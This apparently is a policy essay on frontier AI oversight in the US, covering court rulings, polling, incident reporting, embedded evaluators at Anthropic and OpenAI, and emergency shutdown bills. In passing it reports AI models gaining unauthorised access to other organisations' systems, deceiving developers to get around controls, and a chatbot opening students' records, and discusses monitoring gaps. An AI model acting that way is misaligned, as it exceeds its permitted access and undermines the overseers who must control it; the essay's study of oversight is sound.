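
In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves which interpretation is best. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires testing before a company "deploys" a frontier model, an agency later concludes that internal deployment counts, and a company sues. Under *Chevron*, the agency could win by showing that its interpretation was reasonable. Now it can lose if a judge finds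 the company's interpretation slightly better, and nobody can be sure whether the rule stands until the appeals end.

Congress can still avoid this by expressly giving the agency power to define a term. Judges then mainly check that the agency stays within the limits Congress set. But legislators have to guess which terms will need redefining, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

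The second decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerns who controls the agency. For decades Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss members of certain commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss officials who use it. The majority counted issuing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name as executive power. A serious AI regulator would probably do all three. On the same day the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the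 bank's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI agency would have no such tradition.

A president who controls the agencies can make a reluctant one act quickly, and voters elect the president but not commissioners. The risk is that enforcement follows one person's priorities. Kornbluh notes that when Trump finally threatened agency action on AI in late November, he wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to require the technology to be called "Super Intelligence".

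*Slaughter* also gives Congress a reason to withhold broad powers from agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenting justices all suggested that Congress might never have granted agencies so much authority if they had not been somewhat independent of the president. Gorsuch added that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto to take that authority back. Legislators who distrust this president or the next one may prefer narrow, detailed rules, which go out of date fastest. Congress could instead require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority of them, for any action. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could make it harder for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

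US court rulings have made it harder to design a regulator that is both flexible and independent, and moving faster would not change that. But the rulings explain only part of the gap. Congress had passed no frontier AI law before June 2024 either, and the EU, where US rulings don't apply, took years to pass its AI Act.

### Large majorities and no federal law

Public opinion does not explain the delay. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from September 24 to 28 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked whether AI development in the country was too fast, about right or too slow, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slow". Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

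*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That wording is better than most because it mentions a drawback, but the drawback is abstract. Respondents did not have to weigh a lost job, a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead in AI.

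Question wording clearly affects poll results. Quinnipiac also offered four options for what AI companies should do. Of its respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% compares with 64% in AP-NORC's poll from almost the same week. Quinnipiac mentioned safety in its question and asked what should happen, which may account for much of the difference.

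Both polls also took place less than three weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when AI risk was in the news, but support was already high before then. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% for federal power to block a risky one. In 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults. They found the argument that regulation may harm innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey.

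Such majorities can fail to produce a law for several reasons. One is low salience, meaning that people hold a view but do not vote on it. Someone can favour safety standards but choose a candidate because of grocery prices. As late as July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) noted that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. By contrast, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, according to Stan. People notice a building near home and a higher electricity bill more easily than a model inside a company. Those measures also let the public decide directly, without going through a legislature.

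Party politics matters too. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A politician who takes up the issue cannot rely on an existing reputation for handling it well. The political scientist Matt Levendusky told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach. The parties' voters agree on keeping AI under human control but differ more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. A bill that combined model testing with limits on data centres' pollution might lose Republicans who would have voted for the testing alone.

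Congress also gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. A typical bill needs a committee vote and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president's signature. If each of those five steps had an independent 70% chance of success (an invented figure), the bill would have a 17% chance of becoming law. In practice, AI bills face worse odds, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes and the president opposes a slowdown. After Democrats take control in January, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

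### Did lawmakers hold back on purpose?

The argument so far assumes that the absence of law is a failure, but Congress may have chosen to wait because early rules could have protected large companies from competition, driven research abroad or delayed useful products. The White House has certainly made such a choice. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes AI development as a centrepiece of Trump's economic agenda, and the September accord took the place of new federal rules. Newsom's veto in California and the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk duties are also consistent with deliberate restraint.

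The idea that legislatures are deliberately holding back fits Congress less well. In July 2025 the Senate could have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years, roughly what a legislature committed to restraint would want. Senators instead voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. Some were defending states' rights or child safety laws, so the vote does not prove that they wanted strict rules for frontier AI, but nearly all of them refused to make light regulation the national policy. About half of the 99 AI bills before Congress aim to reduce harms, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, so at least the sponsors of those bills have not decided to wait.

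The budget is another reason for doubt. Waiting makes sense if the government uses the time to learn, and a government that wanted to learn would pay for testing and insist on seeing unreleased models. The administration's request for $28 million is a step in that direction. But the case for patience cannot justify what the US has done so far, which is to make few rules and provide little money to find out whether it needs them.

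Where policymakers chose restraint, faster institutions would not have produced more oversight, and people dispute whether that choice represents the public. Polling on this is mixed. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% said safety should come before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the pollsters did not ask respondents which they would give up.

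## Continuous access to what happens inside AI companies

A government that wants to understand AI before regulating it needs a steady supply of facts about the technology. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that ordinary rule-making could not keep pace with AI. They therefore proposed that governments continually measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could then spot dangerous abilities early and depend less on what companies chose to tell them.

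Governments have since built parts of this. Britain and the US have testing bodies, the EU's AI Office collects documents from developers, and the OECD tracks AI incidents through news reports. But much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted to measure, such as published research and products on sale, was visible from outside the companies. Overseers now also need to know what happens inside them. They can learn this through six channels, each of which has delays and gaps.

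### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, a frontier company tests it for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It publishes the results in a "system card", usually on the day of release. Amodei points out that California and New York already require these cards. Outside testers sometimes get a model earlier, but *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes their access before September 2026 as limited, precarious and often remote.

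A test result applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions. Companies keep adjusting their models and connecting them to new tools, which can add abilities that nobody tested. A test timed for release also comes too late for internal deployment, which may have begun months earlier.

### Reports on internal deployment

California's SB 53 covers some of that earlier period. It requires the largest frontier companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. At METR's 131-day doubling time, AI time horizons grow by about 60% in three months, so the state may be reading about noticeably weaker models than the company is now using. The company also decides what to assess, and the public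 does not see the summaries.

An AI company's internal models can be more capable than its public ones. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's most capable model as of July 15 was used only internally. Tests conducted only at release would have provided no information about that model.

An assessment earlier in the year went further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator examine the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The assessment covered one month, and participation was voluntary.

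### Incident reports

Incident reports tell an authority what has already gone wrong. Industries with older rules usually have to report faster.

| Who must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 1 hour after declaring an emergency; 4 or 8 hours for lesser events |
| US banks | 36 hours after identifying a serious computer incident |
| Frontier companies, New York | 72 hours |
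| Frontier companies, California | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might have argued that it had nothing to report. Yet in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the auditor Anna August (2026) writes that teams inside the company had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders knew.

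She gives a smaller example from her own work, in which a university chatbot meant for questions about the academic calendar started opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the problem but kept no official record of it because no rule required one. She calls this a near miss and wants the law to set a fixed deadline for incident reports. She also wants audits to cover testing environments as well as products. NASA has run a system that collects reports of aviation near misses since 1976. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them more reason to volunteer their mistakes than frontier companies have.

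Deadlines also start only when someone notices the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a fourth case, from January. Gathering material for METR, an outside organisation, led staff to the overlooked transcripts in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A 15-day deadline would not have helped during the seven months when nobody knew about the fourth case.

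Too many reports can also be a problem. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and had ten analysts who could each read 20 a day, it would need 100 working days to read them all. Nuclear plants partly avoid this problem by sorting events by severity before reporting them.

### Records of large training runs

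A register of training runs gives overseers the earliest notice, because they can learn about a model before it exists. Anthropic (2023) suggested to the US government that developers register large runs before starting them and report the computing infrastructure, expected completion date and safety plans. Officials could use the completion date to book testers and obtain security clearances in time.

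President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 calculations, or of learning that it will. The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and a register of such runs misses improvements that companies make later with little extra computing.

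### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that official forms don't cover. SB 53 bars frontier companies from punishing staff who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief directors every quarter. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

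California's protection from retaliation applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Contractors and engineers on other teams who see something alarming have weaker protection. Even protected staff have to decide whether what they saw is serious enough to justify the personal risk of reporting it, so the timing of their reports is unpredictable.

An employee may also resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Ough reports that former colleagues echoed the warning and that it set off the loudest calls yet for government action. Amodei published his call for a slowdown days later. Such public pressure can work quickly, but it depends on a few people giving up their jobs.

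### The September pledges and what followed

Evaluators who work inside a company can in principle follow all of these matters as they happen. On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that such evaluators would report incidents and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. They would get desks and access badges and could publish their main findings on risks, incidents, practices and their own access, without editorial control by Anthropic. Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported the plan.

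On October 15, 33 days later, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

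Anthropic can still redact non-public information. The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Anthropic has therefore largely kept its promise about findings, but outside readers have to take many of them on trust.

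OpenAI took longer to give access and gave less of it. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

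Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of access. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests models for problems such as deception. They can examine at least one unreleased model and read models' step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment from the company.

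Under the terms, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will not see Transluce's findings on the models that customers cannot test themselves.

Conversations with staff are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat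 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An employee with bad news about a manager might well keep quiet under those rules.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which no law required, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms make that conclusion hard to dispute.

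### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's judgement of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic engaged the reviewers before it opened its offices to METR, and they worked only from the internal version of the August report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

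METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. The reassurance is temporary, since the next model may have the abilities these models lacked.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", largely because it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and the company's methods give a safe model a good result 95% of the time. If they would also give a dangerous model a good result 60% of the time, then after a good result the chance of danger is

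(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

The good result has hardly reduced the suspicion. If the methods passed only 5% of dangerous models, the same result would reduce it to about 0.6%. The overseer therefore has to examine the methods as well as the result.

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that its monitoring of its AI agents had gaps, but the internal report also included examples that led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such details was sensible, but even an honest company's public report will tend to look better than the full one, because security is more often a reason to remove weaknesses than strengths.

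Anthropic's public report also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the private data, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that had set a trigger at a factor of two and relied on the public sentence would have had no reason to look further.

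Private documents are not enough, because the company still chooses what goes into them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, partly because of evidence from its own tests, but said the report had not established it. An overseer who sees only published documents can check whether an argument is consistent, but checking whether it is true requires the underlying records and the freedom to ask for ones the company did not think to include.

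Documents also go out of date. The August report described the situation as of July 15, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. METR's assessment of October, which used the new access, came out 21 days after Anthropic announced that access.

### Resident inspectors and stationed bank examiners

The nuclear industry offers a closer precedent for embedded evaluators than banking, which Amodei cited. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the programme to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has traditionally stationed at least two at each site, about 110 nationwide. They walk through the plant, attend its meetings, read its fault records and sometimes arrive at night. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular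 plant employees", and bar the plant from warning staff that they are coming.

An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that familiarity does not make them loyal to it. Inspectors normally alert the NRC, which can issue an order with immediate effect, rather than ordering a shutdown themselves. The agency publishes most of its inspection findings.

Large banks host bigger teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs, and the OCC can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. The OCC generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years. Bank examinations are confidential, unlike nuclear inspection reports, so outsiders often learn how good the supervision was only after something has gone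 wrong.

| | Nuclear plants | Large banks | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | Usually 2 or more per site | About 65 at JPMorgan in 2012 | 6 | 6 from Apollo Research |
| Right of access | Federal rules | Federal law | Company's commitment | Contracts |
| Time limit | 7 years per inspector | About 5 years for the lead examiner | Ongoing access | 6 weeks to 4 months |
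| Can their organisation order changes? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Findings | Mostly public | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions | Public in part |

Both systems have failed badly. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had known about acid deposits but had not recognised the danger. The agency had considered ordering an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February. Its inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

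In 2012, JPMorgan traders lost at least $6.2 billion in an office where the OCC had stationed nobody. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that examiners had failed to pursue it. At Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the OCC's own review found that examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints by early 2010 and had not properly followed them up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

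These cases are a reason not to expect too much from six evaluators, but they don't show that access is useless, because accidents that inspectors prevent rarely make the news. Only at JPMorgan were examiners clearly looking in the wrong place. In the other cases, overseers had warning signs and did too little about them. More people and regular rotation might have helped at JPMorgan or Davis-Besse, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors needed to turn their warnings into orders sooner.

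In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. The last objection is the hardest to answer while access depends on a promise, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave after a bad report. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, and California wants mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

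### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about outsiders seeing how they train models. A rival that learned a new training method could save months of work, which would speed up the race that many supporters of oversight want to slow. The worry is greater when one evaluator works with competing companies, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. For this reason, OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

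The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger argument against publishing information than against giving overseers access to it. Bank examiners see the trading positions of competing banks, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison. Private evaluators are mostly bound by contracts, so a law that gave them access would probably need similar penalties.

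Access also creates a security risk. Spies may target anyone who can reach a model's files, and a stolen copy might be impossible to recover. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on company machines in company offices, without taking copies away. OpenAI's pilots use a secure on-site environment, and METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware. Six more people also add little risk at a company with thousands of employees. But a government database holding every company's most sensitive records would be a much more attractive target, so overseers have reason to inspect many records on site instead of collecting them.

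The cost looks manageable. If six frontier companies each hosted 20 evaluators, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including equipment, the total would be $60 million a year, about six times the current budget of the US testing centre. At their latest quarterly rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend that much on federal lobbying in two years. Company staff time would add to the cost, as would delays if researchers had to wait for evaluators.

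Smaller developers could find such duties much harder to bear. The California and New York laws try to spare them by applying the main requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such thresholds free them from extra work. Resident evaluators would be easier than paperwork to confine to the largest companies, because a startup's customers cannot use a contract to impose an inspector on it as they can with paperwork.

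## Rules and emergency powers that work without a new vote

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic may find a dangerous model, but they cannot order anyone to stop using it. An official needs legal power to do that, and a legislature that waits for the danger before granting that power will often be too late. Legislators can instead vote in advance on what must happen if a certain condition arises. In the invented example with the 45-day window, such a rule cut the deciding stage from 60 days to one.

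Rules written in advance can also be more representative than decisions officials improvise in a crisis. Before an emergency, legislators have time to hold hearings on a rule, and voters can remove them for getting it wrong. The official who later applies the rule has much less to decide.

### Triggers

US stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close. The rule applies for most of the trading day, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious. It halted trading four times in March 2020. Similarly, if an AI model broke into a well-defended test network unaided, a law could bar the company from releasing it until evaluators confirmed that its safeguards work.

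Banking law has a trigger with heavier consequences. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open, which made the losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below fixed levels. At the lowest level, they generally have to close the bank within 90 days. The rule makes it harder for supervisors to delay out of sympathy or under political pressure, but capital figures often fall only after the damage is done. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when its depositors fled in 2023, so the rule did not require regulators to act.

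An AI trigger that relied on tests just before release would have the same weakness, because those tests come too late for internal deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a more basic problem when it commented that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Legislators cannot sensibly attach a legal consequence to a test score before the test exists.

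Lawmakers could instead make an event the trigger. If a model gets out of its test environment and into another organisation's computers, investigators can usually establish that without any new science, but by then the attack has already happened. A law can also make an expert's judgement the trigger, which allows earlier action but gives the company more to dispute.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as when METR judged that Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk but could not confidently rule out misalignment. On that evidence, a regulator could refuse permission if the law required the company to prove that its model was safe, but the company could go ahead if the government had to prove that the model was dangerous.

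Kornbluh wants companies to carry the burden of proof, as they do with new drugs. An American drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so if the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market. Human trials, by contrast, may begin 30 days after the company submits its plan unless the FDA objects. Drug law is therefore strictest when a product is about to reach the most people. That arrangement suits AI less well, because a model can attack outside computers or help build its successor before anyone buys it.

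Putting the burden of proof on developers also requires a test that a safe model could pass. Without good testing methods, officials would have to block almost everything or accept weak proof. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would match the requirements to the danger, so developers of low-risk models would have little to prove. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would then set safeguards for each level, much as health officials do for laboratories that handle germs.

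### When an agency misses its deadline

All of this depends on an agency writing the standards. American agencies often miss the deadlines Congress sets, and when a court finds an agency late, it usually just orders a new schedule. Kornbluh therefore wants default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, and cites hazardous-waste law as the model.

In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how companies had to treat hundreds of hazardous wastes before burying them, and set deadlines for successive groups of wastes. If the EPA missed a deadline before the last one, companies could still bury the wastes in that group, but only under stricter conditions. If a waste still had no treatment standard by the last deadline, May 8, 1990, burying it would become illegal. Lawyers called these provisions "hammers".

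A chemical company normally gains from every month that a rule is late, but the hammers meant that it needed the EPA to finish on time. A missed deadline would trigger a ban, which would have been much worse for the company than a treatment standard. The EPA issued the last large set of standards on the day of the final deadline, but a federal appeals court struck down parts of that rule in 1992.

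Congress could make each AI company's published safety framework legally binding if no federal safety standard exists by a certain date. A stricter default would ban new releases above a certain level of ability. People who prefer the default have a reason to obstruct the agency writing the standard. A company might lobby for delay if the default were mild, and under the stricter default, an official who wanted a ban might let the deadline pass.

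### Ordering a stop before a judge rules

Some dangers will not fit any trigger that legislators thought of, so most proposals also include an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, shows in detail how one could work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised:

1. The largest frontier companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, hire a licensed outside auditor, who can see unredacted records at any time.
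2. An auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if the danger is too close. The order can stop development, release or internal use, and it expires after 45 days.
4. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
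5. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by helping someone make or use certain weapons, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Smaller frontier companies would not need the auditor, so the Secretary would have to learn about their models some other way.

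The expiry dates make the Secretary reconsider. They also limit the harm a mistake can do, although a provisional order followed by a final one could still stop a model for 135 days, slightly longer than METR's 131-day doubling time. An expiry date constrains an official less if the same official can keep renewing the order. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The FRONTIER summary doesn't mention a limit on renewals, but a court could examine each new finding.

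In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The process could be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But the government would have to persuade a judge with no technical training before the release was blocked, perhaps with evidence that evaluators had gathered only that week.

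Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that courts can enforce, but warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, is harsher, arguing that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that Commerce would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar limit, since federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders.

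An order to stop is also useless if the company cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced in the House, would require the biggest developers to maintain a reliable way to shut down their models. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

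### What California has and what it may add

California has laws on AI disclosure and auditing, but it cannot yet order a dangerous model stopped. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state this power. A state agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts Newsom had convened by executive order in September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the recommendations and the existing laws.

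| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53) | Law, in force since January |
| A framework for independent organisations that assess AI models (SB 813) | Law, recently signed |
| A state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (AB 1405) | Law, recently signed |
| Baseline safety standards that the state sets for all AI companies | Recommendation |
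| Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Recommendation |
| Verified shutdown procedures, and state power to order an immediate shutdown | Recommendation |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommendation |

The two new auditing laws help create a supply of qualified auditors, and the recommendations would oblige companies to use them. Kornbluh describes the result as continuous oversight of the largest companies by state-licensed auditors. The state would then have a source of warnings even if a company chose not to report. One adviser, Stanford professor Rob Reich, complained that a frontier company's cafeteria currently gets more oversight than its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

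The proposed baseline standards would apply to every AI company, while SB 53 places its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The standards would need to be far lighter for a three-person startup than for OpenAI, or they could strengthen the large companies they are meant to restrain.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect around the start of 2028. California's legislature can make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which might save several months. The auditors would still need time to hire staff and learn how each company works.

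Other Californians wanted a more powerful regulator. One proposed ballot measure would let a new commission delay expansions of an AI company's capabilities in limited circumstances, issue emergency orders and revoke annual certifications, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which reviews such proposals. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

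### The federal proposals

Federal law currently offers even less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. Several stronger proposals are before Congress, but none is law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Schiff had already called in September for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

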